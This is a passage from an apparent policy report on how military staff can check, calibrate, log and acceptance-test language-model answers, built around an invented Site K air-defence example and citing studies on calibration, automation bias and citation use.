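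Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Counting ties as half, the model in the example scores about 0.55, barely above the 0.50 of a model that always states 65% confidence. A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The example model scores 0.245 and the uniform 65% model scores 0.228, because the example model's overconfidence raises its score more than its slight ability to separate right answers from wrong ones lowers it. A buyer should ask for AUROC alongside ECE or the Brier score, since neither of those shows by itself whether the confidence figures help find the wrong answers.

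### How well calibrated current models are

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released up to mid-2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but 79% of their answers were correct. They were overconfident on hard tasks, such as logic puzzles from the law school admission test, and underconfident on easy ones, such as school science questions.

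One test varied the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The models received a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at death, and gave the probability that the guess would be within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, they gave an average probability of 34.2%, but the true figure, based on official life tables, was 9.6%. Across all margins, the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, averaged 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for the others. This is a good argument for using a reasoning model when the stated probability matters. The results also suggest caution, because staff are likely to want a second opinion on hard questions, where overconfidence is greatest.

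ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Random guessing with an honest 25% confidence would score a Brier of 0.1875, and five models did worse.

| Model or person | Right answers | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
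| GPT-5 (standard reasoning effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The two Gemini 3.1 models differ greatly in calibration, so brand name and a recent release date are poor guides to it. A headquarters that switched from the large model to the small one to save money would get much less reliable confidence figures, and might not notice any change in the prose.

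A quarter of the questions asked for facts that the models could not find out, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models mostly gave their confidence as 25%, the right figure for a guess among four options, although they guessed correctly more often than that. Encouragingly, they could signal that they lacked information. But the questions came without documents, so the test does not show whether a model lowers its confidence when its only evidence is a doubtful partner report. The human comparison is also weak because it relies on one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question.

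Both studies predate GPT-6 Astra, and developers publish little calibration data of their own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures. They also note that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Researchers have not settled what counts as one prediction in a long written answer. An armed force that wants calibration figures for intelligence summaries will have to split the summaries into single claims and check those against known outcomes.

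### What models mean by "likely"

Operators see confidence expressed in words more often than in numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of 11 probability expressions, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did but gave most of them somewhat higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People disagree widely about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50.

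In another test, the models converted a number into a word and then, in a separate session, converted the word back. Most were reasonably consistent, but a few did no better than chance. An agency could run this check in an afternoon before letting a tool write likelihoods.

These results show how models define expressions of confidence, but a model can define "very likely" as 90% and still be right only 70% of the time when it uses the term. Duan and colleagues tested whether such expressions track accuracy in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, both old models by now. They scored 115 expressions using the values that people assign to them, then checked whether the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The scores did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the answers it expressed more confidently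 were less likely to be right.

One proposed remedy is to set the probability each confidence word stands for by checking how often the model's answers with that word were right. An agency could adapt this to the terms in ICD 203. If answers that a model calls "very likely" prove right 65% of the time, the software should display "likely" instead. The agency would need to base the correction on questions similar to those the operators ask, because a model's record on science quizzes may not carry over to locating launchers. It would also need to repeat the correction after each model update.

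### When R1 and R2 disagree

The right word for Site K depends on how the system combines the reports. Suppose R1 alone leaves a 30% chance that the battalion moved out within the next two days, or odds of 3 to 7. As in the earlier calculation, R2 multiplies the odds by four, raising them to 12 to 7.

| Treatment of the reports | Probability of departure | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|
| Uses R1 and R2, gives R3 no weight | 63% | Likely |
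| Uses R1 and R2, counts R3 as a second source | 87% | Very likely |
| Ignores R1 (starting from even odds), gives R3 no weight | 80% | Likely or very likely |
| Ignores R1 and counts R3 as a second source | 94% | Very likely |

The numbers are invented, but in this example double counting alone changes the term. The original answer makes both mistakes and also states as fact that the unit has left, which even the last row does not justify.

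R1 and R2 may not conflict if some or all of the launchers left between the two dates. A model that reports only "conflicting evidence" does not help the officer distinguish such a departure from an error in R2. ICD 203 is more useful here because its standards for analysts include considering the age of their information and, where appropriate, naming indicators that would change a judgment.

A good answer might read as follows:

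> The battalion has likely left Site K. Confidence in this judgment is low because it depends on one partner source of uncertain reliability, who reported the departure on 5 March (R2). Imagery from 3 March showed launchers at the site (R1), so they would have had to leave within about two days. A press article of 6 March (R3) repeats R2 and adds no evidence. New imagery of launchers at the site would overturn the judgment, while a sighting of the battalion elsewhere would strengthen it.

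The answer keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as ICD 203 requires. It also gives the officer something specific to request, a new image of the site. An image showing the site empty would support the judgment but not prove it, because crews can hide mobile launchers under nets or trees nearby.

The tests of research systems with misleading documents and overstated claims give some reason to doubt that a model would produce such an answer unprompted. But neither isolates the effect of a report's date, reliability or origin, so they do not show which of these a model would get wrong at Site K.

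An agency can check this by changing one feature of the file at a time. If testers swap the dates of R1 and R2, the stated likelihood of a departure should fall sharply, because the imagery is now the later report. If they describe the partner's source as reliable, the likelihood should rise. If they delete R3, it should stay the same, and a drop would show that the system had counted R3 as separate evidence.

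### What senior officials asked for

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how to convey AI-related uncertainty to senior decision-makers. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned the study from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. CETaS interviewed or held focus groups with 30 analysts and officials, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional threat to an election.

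The officials scrutinised AI findings much more than they would other intelligence. None of them was comfortable with results that nobody could explain, and they wanted corroboration from other sources before acting. They trusted AI more to detect events than to determine causes. A minority asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained the model. These participants then led the discussion, and others could not follow parts of it. One official who admitted to knowing little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

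Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend presenting information in layers. The main text should be clear to any reader, with technical information available on request and optional expert briefings before important decisions. Analysts would reduce a model's many error statistics to two, accuracy and past consistency, and combine these into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help determine the probability terms and the statement of analytical confidence in the final product, but the decision-maker would not see it as a separate number.

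This suits the imaginary system in the exercise, a classifier with a fixed task and measurable error rates, but is less suited to a general chatbot, which has no fixed error rates. Combining the figures could also hide the cause of the doubt. At Site K, the model may be excellent at summarising reports while R2 is unreliable, and the commander could not tell from a single middling rating whether to get a better model or a new image. Reporting the two figures separately would be better, at least to the analyst.

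The text of R2 can confirm that an AI summary of R2 is accurate, but it does not give the officials the corroboration they want. The two agree because they have the same origin, so the text adds no further evidence of a departure.

The study has limits for military use. Hughes and colleagues excluded operational and tactical decisions, and the officials knew that researchers were watching them. The proposed process also relies on an analyst to interpret the error statistics for the decision-maker. A watch officer who questions a chatbot directly has to interpret them alone. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, it is still unclear how even trained analysts use the uncertainty information that such models provide.

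## How operators use sources and explanations

The rules are based on the assumption that officers will trust traceable and understandable output about as much as it deserves. But the watch officer might read only the first line of the Site K answer and forward it, even if the system supplied good citations, reasons and a calibrated likelihood. Few experiments have tested whether military staff use such aids well, and those with civilians give the assumption little support.

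### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Operators can fall short of this through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves, or through algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer their own judgment even when the machine is more reliable.

Trusting an automated system too much or too little can kill people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which three people died after the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles failed. The established practice of favouring the automated settings contributed to the accidents. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give an example of the opposite error. They write that when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran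 Air Flight 655 in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission). The Site K answer could lead to both, because the officer may take "the unit has left" as fact and may never look for the imagery (R1), which nothing on the screen mentions. Opening both citations, the partner report (R2) and the press article (R3), would help only with the first error, because the officer would still not see R1.

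More trust helps only if officers place it in the correct answers. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. An explanation that persuades an officer to accept all 100 answers raises trust, but it also leads the officer to act on ten wrong answers. A useful explanation would make the officer more willing to accept the 90 correct answers and less willing to accept the ten wrong ones. An experiment that measures only average trust cannot distinguish these two effects.

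Accurate systems can make operators check less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This makes sense, because an officer who has opened fifty citations without finding a fault has little reason to open the next one.

### What the operator needs to see

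Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed an influential model of agent transparency, which sets out what a system should show its operator. It builds on situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The model has one level for each of these three parts.

| Level | What the system shows | Example for Site K |
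|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it is doing | It searched the file and is answering from R2 and R3 |
| 2 | Why | It preferred R2 to R1 because R2 is newer |
| 3 | What it expects | The battalion has likely left, but new imagery could overturn this |

Chen and colleagues were thinking of robots and similar agents, whose plans and movements a screen can display. With a language model, the three levels are not equally dependable. Ordinary software can fill in level 1 from its record of the search. The model usually generates the text for level 2, which may not describe the real cause of the answer. Level 3 is only as good as the model's calibration. A designer with limited screen space should therefore start with level 1, including a list of reports on Site K that the answer does not cite.

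In a 2022 report for the Air Force, the US National Academies reviewed the wider field of human-AI teaming. They concluded that people will have to manage AI systems in complex situations for the foreseeable future, and that managing a system requires understanding what it is doing. The report distinguishes transparency, which helps an operator follow a system in real time, from explanation, which mostly looks back at how the system reached a result. A watch officer who has only two minutes needs transparency more. Because the report is also a research agenda, it is better evidence that these needs exist than that any particular display meets them.

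### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a national security task, with 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some features of the aircraft hidden. In most test rounds, participants gave an answer, then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right and whether the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

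The predicted chance that a participant would change an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. If the same holds for military staff, a one-hour introduction to GenAI.mil could make cautious users overconfident.

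However, changing an answer could be the right choice, since half of the advice was correct. Someone who changed 25% of answers may have relied on the AI more sensibly than someone who changed 16%. The curve shows who tends to follow an AI's advice, but not whether they follow it when it is right. Participants also had good reason to want help, as they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5.

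Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. In only those rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

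The cadets also paid attention to what they were told about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging because it suggests that military users will take test results into account if they receive them in advance.

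It is less clear that military training caused the difference. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52%, and a person who can recognise the wing shape needs an adviser less. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets had also lived through three more years of news about AI. Training is a plausible explanation, as Kahn and colleagues argue, but they concede that their experiment cannot prove it.

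Their figures on algorithm aversion look doubtful. They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases, where a case is an easier round in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. They count 516 such cases for the cadets. But each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice is

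236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The AI should have contradicted the cadet in only about half of these, because it was right in a random half of the rounds. The 516 cases therefore probably include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet from the start. A cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed would then count as averse to algorithms. The same problem would make the 8.3% and 18.2% too low, since people who had already made the AI's mistake had no need to change their answer.

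Both experiments may understate automation bias because participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a watch officer usually sees the model's answer first. The experiments also could not measure errors of omission, and the advice included no sources or reasons that participants could check.

### Whether people open citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online, who each asked GPT-4 ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. GPT-4 had not used the cited pages. Software found them afterwards by searching the web for pages that matched the answer, and for some participants it replaced them with random links from other people's questions.

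Participants trusted answers more when they included citations. According to the paper's abstract, the effect held even with random links, but the detailed results are more mixed. Participants trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant links, and when they had looked at a random link, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 compared with 7.73). This suggests that irrelevant citations raise trust mainly among people who do not look at them.

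Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and 58% of participants never checked any. Even these figures overstate how much participants checked, because a "check" meant moving the mouse over the citation, which displayed the web address but not the page.

Readers did not trust answers with five citations more than answers with one. This is mildly reassuring for Site K, where the answer cites two reports, R2 and R3, from a single source, but trust ratings do not show whether a reader would treat those reports as independent evidence.

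People who checked citations trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that doubt leads people to check, but people may instead have lost trust because the web address disappointed them. The experiment does not separate the two explanations. The researchers also did not score whether the answers were right, so the extra trust in cited answers may have been partly deserved.

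Later research on several chatbots found similar behavior. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users seldom interacted with references. The rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction remained high even with systems whose references were less accurate. Search engines may have accustomed people to reading answers without opening the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) cites earlier findings that summaries and similar features on search pages can reduce clicks on links.

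None of this research involved military tasks. An officer with a real question about air defences has more reason to check the answer than a participant in Ding and colleagues' experiment, where the sample question was how far away the Moon is. For staff paperwork, though, an officer's reason to check is closer to that of the people in these studies.

### An assistant under time pressure

Operators often consult a model while they are doing something else. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, tested this with ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none of whom had military experience. Each participant directed a drone, a patrol boat, guards and other units to protect a simulated site, both with and without an assistant that used OpenAI models and US Army training manuals. The assistant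 suggested the next step and gave its reasons on request. Low-demand sessions had five threats, which appeared one after another, and high-demand sessions had fourteen, some at the same time.

The assistant did not measurably improve performance. In the high-demand sessions, participants resolved 41.4% of threats with it and 42.1% without it. They investigated 67.1% of threats with it and 83.6% without it, a difference of about two threats out of fourteen. Divided attention is a likely reason. Eye tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, and about 25% less time watching the simulation than when they worked alone.

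They also asked few questions. In an average session, a participant gave about four yes-or-no replies and asked one question of their own. This suggests that busy users may never open reasons and technical details kept one click away, as CETaS recommended for senior officials. Yet some of the assistant's answers needed checking. For example, it told one user that more armed units were available when there was only one.

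Price and colleagues give good reasons not to generalise too far. The task was simple enough that participants may have had little to ask, and the assistant wrote dense text and had no information on where the units were. A study of ten beginners also cannot show how a trained operations room would perform with a better tool. But the loss of attention is likely to recur wherever someone has to read paragraphs while watching a changing situation.

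The 2026 air operations study by Dantas and colleagues had suitable participants, but it has not yet tested how they work with the AI system. Four Brazilian Air Force image analysts, each with at least four years' experience, took the doctrine test and wrote a target report without AI. In a planned second phase, the same analysts will write the report with the system's help. Apart from the test scores, the results so far show only that the analysts found the manual report hard work, rating its mental demand at 6.0 out of 7.

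The ten-question test still shows that there may be little time for checking. The analysts averaged 26.5 minutes, and the system took 20.3 minutes with justifications. If an analyst waits for the system and then checks its work, the 6.2 minutes saved allow 37 seconds of checking per question before the two together become slower than the analyst alone. Faster hardware would help, since the system ran on a laptop, and the analyst could do other work while it ran.

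### Whether explanations improve joint performance

An explanation can raise a person's trust in a system without improving joint performance, which is how well the person and the system do together. Some of the studies that Ding and colleagues cite report that explanations increase trust, while others report no effect. Ding and colleagues also cite evidence that people who report more trust do not necessarily rely on the system more.

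*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that unfaithful explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, the most effective designs for reducing automation bias prompt users to think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are simplistic or demand a lot of mental effort can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

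These results are consistent if we distinguish explanations that argue for an answer from those that help the reader check it. "R2 is the newest report, so the unit has left" is a reason to believe the answer. "R2, paragraph 9, from one source of uncertain reliability" shows the officer where to look and what to doubt. Both might count as explanations in an experiment, but only the second makes an error easier to find. The wording of a forecast can make a similar difference. Probasco and colleagues suggest that, instead of "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", a system could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. The reader can then ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble the present one.

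Requiring a model to explain its answer can also change the answer. When Dantas and colleagues required a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to justify its choices, its score on the ten questions fell from seven to five. They suggest that an early mistake in the justification led the model to a wrong choice. The justifications may not have caused the drop, since it was only two questions and another setting also differed between the two runs. The two larger models scored the same with and without justifications.

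### The arithmetic of checking

If a share e of answers contains an error and reviewers detect a share d of the errors, the share of answers with an undetected error is

e × (1 − d)

The table applies this to 100 answers, of which ten contain an error. The detection rates are invented.

| How reviewers check | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 0 | 10 |
| They check every answer and detect 60% of errors | 6 | 4 |
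| The same, but a persuasive explanation cuts detection to 40% | 4 | 6 |
| They check one answer in ten at random and detect 60% of the errors in those | 0.6 | 9.4 |

With the persuasive explanation, 50% more errors pass, although the model is no less accurate. Even more pass in the last row, where the rate of checking is close to what Ding and colleagues observed. Real users catch more errors than this if their doubts lead them to check the answers that are wrong, but a fluent answer with two working citations raises few doubts.

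The formula also helps interpret Lyell and Coiera's finding. Suppose a better model makes errors in only 2% of its answers, but its users become so complacent that they detect only 20% of those errors. Then 1.6% of answers contain an undetected error, compared with 4% before. The better model is still safer, but its users' review adds little protection.

Checking also takes time. Suppose a brief contains 20 claims, each with one source, and opening and reading a source takes a minute, so checking the whole brief takes 20 minutes. If 10% of the claims are wrong, the brief will contain two errors on average. If the officer detects 60% of errors, he or she will catch 1.2 on average, or one for about every 17 minutes of checking. If a persuasive explanation cuts the detection rate to 40%, that rises to 25 minutes per error caught.

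An explanation that lowers the detection rate may still help if it speeds up checking. Without it, an officer with only ten minutes can check half the brief and will catch 0.6 errors on average. If the explanation halves the time per check by identifying the relevant sentence in each source, the officer can check all 20 claims and will catch 0.8 errors on average, even at the lower detection rate of 40%. A trial should therefore measure both detection and time, because an explanation that looks harmful when reviewers have an hour may help when they have ten minutes.

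### When there is no time to check

The strongest objection to this checking is that there is no time for it in war. Perry writes that many commanders prefer a quick 80% solution to a perfect one that arrives too late, and that a leader who decides faster than the enemy gains an edge. Probasco and colleagues mention a similar rule from General Colin Powell, that a commander should decide with 40% to 70% of the information, since a decision that waits for more tends to come too late. By this reasoning, the watch officer should pass on the Site K answer at once. If the aircraft waits while someone reads three reports, the troops it was meant to supply may run out of ammunition before it arrives.

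The objection is sound where seconds count, as with an incoming missile, but few current uses of language models are that urgent. A report to Congress can wait 20 minutes, and so can most plans for the following day. Checking also doesn't necessarily cancel the gain in speed. If the daily summary from US Transportation Command's tool contained 20 claims, one person could check them all in 20 minutes, still far less than the hours of staff work the tool replaced. Perry himself adds that a flawed decision is still flawed when it is made instantaneously.

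The pressure to hurry also comes partly from the organisation. Probasco and colleagues warn that superiors who assume AI reduces the time and staff needed may provide too little of both. They cite a report in +972 Magazine that Israel's targeting systems Lavender and Gospel had extensive oversight before October 2023 and much less afterwards. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds per target were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. In both accounts, policy set the limits on how operators worked.

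One reply to the objection is that officers can check more when the stakes are higher. Probasco and colleagues recommend using context and risk to set criteria for when a unit may use a system, and want commanders to be able to withdraw it when conditions change. An officer can apply the same idea within a single brief by checking only the claims that would change the decision if they were false. For the flight past Site K, the officer would check the claim that the battalion has left by reading three reports, which takes a few minutes. This works only if the officer can tell which claims matter and nobody later reuses the unchecked ones for a more serious purpose.

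Another reply is to check the model and the facts before the crisis. Perry argues that in fast operations commanders have to trust that others have vetted the model, and should not expect it to provide explanations in real time. Probasco and colleagues add that a commander should regularly certify the whole unit, because the environment keeps changing. Vetting cannot show whether a particular answer is wrong, so headquarters staff should also keep a checked list of air defence sites with the date of the last imagery of each. The watch officer can then compare the model's answer with the list in seconds. The entry for Site K would show launchers on 3 March.

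Training should help too. Probasco and colleagues propose that operators study a system, practise with it and then qualify on it, with tailored examinations for those whose systems support lethal decisions. They name a programme at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as an early leader. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training, but Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason to avoid superficial courses. Practice should include invented files with known errors, so that officers experience being misled by a well-cited answer before it happens in an operation.

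The last reply is to have the software prompt officers to verify answers, which is closest to what Romeo and Conti's review supports. The software could ask for the officer's own estimate before it displays the model's answer, as the aircraft experiments did. It could also require a short entry before the officer forwards an answer about enemy forces. Such prompts need trials with military staff, because people who see one on every memo will soon click through it without reading, which is a reason to reserve them for answers that affect lives. For Site K, two fields would be enough, one for the number of independent sources and one for the date of the last direct observation. The officer could not fill in the date from R2 and R3, and would have to look for R1.

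## Records, tests and enforcement

Suppose the watch officer forwards the model's answer that the battalion has left Site K, and a planner routes a transport aircraft past the site, but the launchers are still there. A year later, an investigator wants to know how the model produced that answer. The model does not store the exchange, so the investigator depends on what the software saved at the time.

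### What a record has to contain

To reconstruct the answer, the investigator would need at least the following. The entries are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry for Site K | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and earlier conversation | "Is the battalion still at Site K?" | Whether the question suggested its own answer |
| System instructions | "Answer briefly. Cite report numbers." | Why the answer has no caveats |
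| Model version | The vendor's exact identifier, not just the product name | Whether the vendor has changed the model since |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, at most two passages | How far chance affected the wording |
| Retrieved passages | Full text of R2 and R3 on that day, and the rank of R1 | Whether the search missed the imagery |
| Output | "The unit has left", citing R2 and R3 | What the officer read |
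| Human edits | The officer deleted the report numbers | Who removed the sources |
| Decision | The planner's route, the time and the approving officer | Whether anyone acted on the answer |

The retrieved passages matter most at Site K, and a designer can easily save too little of them. If the log contains only the partner report (R2) and the press article (R3), it does not show whether the imagery report (R1) was missing from the collection, inaccessible from the officer's account or just below the ranking cut-off. Each fault needs a different fix, so the log should include the whole ranked list. It should also include the text of the reports, not only links, because if the partner service has since corrected R2, a link may open a different version from the one the model received.

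People edit the chatbot's answers and make the decision in slide software and planning systems, outside the chatbot. The chatbot could attach a short reference number to every answer, which officers would copy along with the text. Without it, an investigator who starts from the slide has to search the chatbot's logs for a sentence that someone may have reworded.

Perry also wants military models to log their inputs, processing steps and outputs. He cites Operation Eagle Claw, the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. A review afterwards exposed breakdowns in planning, coordination and risk assessment, and he argues that the reviewers needed only a credible record of the planners' decisions to find them.

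Storage is not a serious obstacle. Five passages of 1,024 tokens, the most that the Brazilian Air Force system passes to its model, take up about 20 kilobytes, so a full record might need 30. If the half a million people who use GenAI.mil nearly every day each asked ten questions, the logs would grow each day by

500,000 × 10 × 30 kB = 150 GB

That is about 55 terabytes a year, which fits on a handful of hard disks.

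A log with classified passages needs the same protection as the passages themselves, and an enemy who read a year of prompts would learn what a headquarters was planning. The log also has to be protected from tampering by people it might embarrass. A common method is to store a hash of each entry in the next one. Anyone who alters an entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the stored copy. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry, and another office that held a copy of the latest hash could still detect it.

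### Why the same prompt may give a different answer

An investigator with a complete record can run the prompt again, but may get a different answer even if the record is accurate. One cause is sampling. The model gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ / τ)

The sum covers all candidates, and τ is a setting called temperature. Suppose the only candidates are "left", with a score of 2, and "remains", with a score of 1. The software picks "left" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. A developer can remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero, or by saving the number that starts the random generator.

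Some variation remains because computers round numbers. If a computer kept only three significant digits and added 1, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right, it would round 1.004 to 1.00 both times and end with 1.00. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 1.008 and round this to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and they add an enormous number of terms for each token. A server usually processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The officer's answer can therefore depend slightly on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

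These differences matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores, but one different token may change the rest of the text. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching, the probability of a 500-token answer being identical would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

Over a year, vendor updates are probably the largest cause, and the vendor may have withdrawn the old version. An armed force that runs an open model can keep a copy of its parameters. A customer of a commercial service needs a contract that requires the vendor to keep old versions available.

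The saved output is therefore the evidence of what the officer read, and reruns can help show why the model produced it. If the old version of the model still exists, the investigator can run the saved prompt 100 times unchanged and 100 times with R1, the imagery report that the search missed. If 80 of the outputs without R1 report a departure and only 30 of those with it do, the missing report probably contributed to the error. If the counts are 80 without R1 and 78 with it, a better search would have made little difference.

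### Records of agents

At each step, an agent's model chooses an action (such as a search), the software carries it out, and the result goes into the prompt for the next step. A small difference in an early step can lead the agent to different documents. If each step had a 99% chance of coming out the same, a 100-step task would repeat exactly only about 37% of the time.

The record of an agent's work has to include every action, its result and the account whose permissions the agent used. If several agents share a task, the record also has to include their messages and notes. Suppose one agent reads R2 and R3 and wrongly notes that two reports confirm the departure, and a second agent drafts the answer from that note. The second agent's log would show a correct summary of the note, so an investigator would have to trace the answer to the note, and the note to both reports, to find the error.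 Notes need this scrutiny because Hirsch and colleagues found far more mistakes in notes that combined documents than in extracts from single ones.

Some agents can also change the data they work with. If an agent deletes R1 as outdated, later searches run on a different collection, and a rerun would have to start from the collection as it was before the deletion. A log of changes makes this possible if the software also keeps what the agent deleted.

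### What the intelligence rules require agencies to keep

ICD 505, ODNI's directive on AI, requires intelligence agencies to track the provenance of their AI throughout its life. The agencies' chief AI officer, whom the Director of National Intelligence appoints, must designate a central registry where each agency must document its models. The chief AI officer decides what an entry contains. The investigator could learn from an entry who supplied a model and when the agency adopted it, but not which version produced the watch officer's answer. To identify the version, the log needs an identifier that matches the registry.

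Agencies must also audit their AI periodically, in a way that lets their staff review and verify the results, and test it for unexpected shifts in performance. The directive lets them set the intervals. If an agency expects a change to its AI that could seriously disrupt another agency's work, it must notify the chief AI officer at least 30 days ahead. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the Department of War's aim of using new commercial models within 30 days of release. To meet both, an agency subject to them, such as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, would have to send the notice no later than the day of the release.

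ICD 505 sets no period for keeping prompts or answers. ICD 206, ODNI's sourcing directive, sets retention periods only for the sources of covered products. An agency must keep its copy of a cited web page, chat transcript or other changeable source for at least one year. For a product whose judgments are meant to hold for a stated time, the period is that time or five years, whichever is shorter.

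An analyst who cites the chatbot for the departure creates a duty to keep the transcript, because the duty applies to cited sources. Citing R2 instead is better practice but creates no such duty, so the more careful citation can leave a poorer record of what the model did. Even an agency that keeps the transcript may delete it after 12 months, before an investigator asks for it. It would make more sense to keep the transcript for as long as the record of the decision it supported.

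### From a principle to an acceptance test

Logs help explain a failure afterwards. To check that failures are rare enough, an armed force also needs an acceptance test that a system must pass before anyone relies on it. Turning a principle such as "traceable" into a test requires choosing a sample of questions, a scoring rule and a threshold.

Testers should sample at random from questions that officers have asked, because a vendor's own questions are likely to suit its system. For a tool that covers enemy air defences, they could draw 300 questions from the past six months of logs, along with the files as they stood at the time, which is another use for saved passages.

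The scoring rule has to be precise enough that two scorers usually reach the same verdict. An answer might fail if no report supports one of its statements, if it presents reports with a common origin as separate sources, or if it omits a direct observation that counts against its conclusion. The Site K answer would fail this test, although its citation recall and precision are perfect.

The threshold is the highest failure rate that the headquarters will accept. Suppose this is 1%, and the system answers all 300 questions without a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The rate at which the probability falls to 5% is

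p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a system answers 300 test questions without a failure, testers can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, because a system with a rate of 1% or more would do this less than 5% of the time. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so testers would need about 3,000 such trials to show a rate below 0.1%.

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest questions, but it rejects many good systems. The table gives the number of questions needed to show a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, for each number of failures allowed. The last column shows how often a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass.

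| Failures allowed | Questions needed | Chance that a system with a 0.5% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
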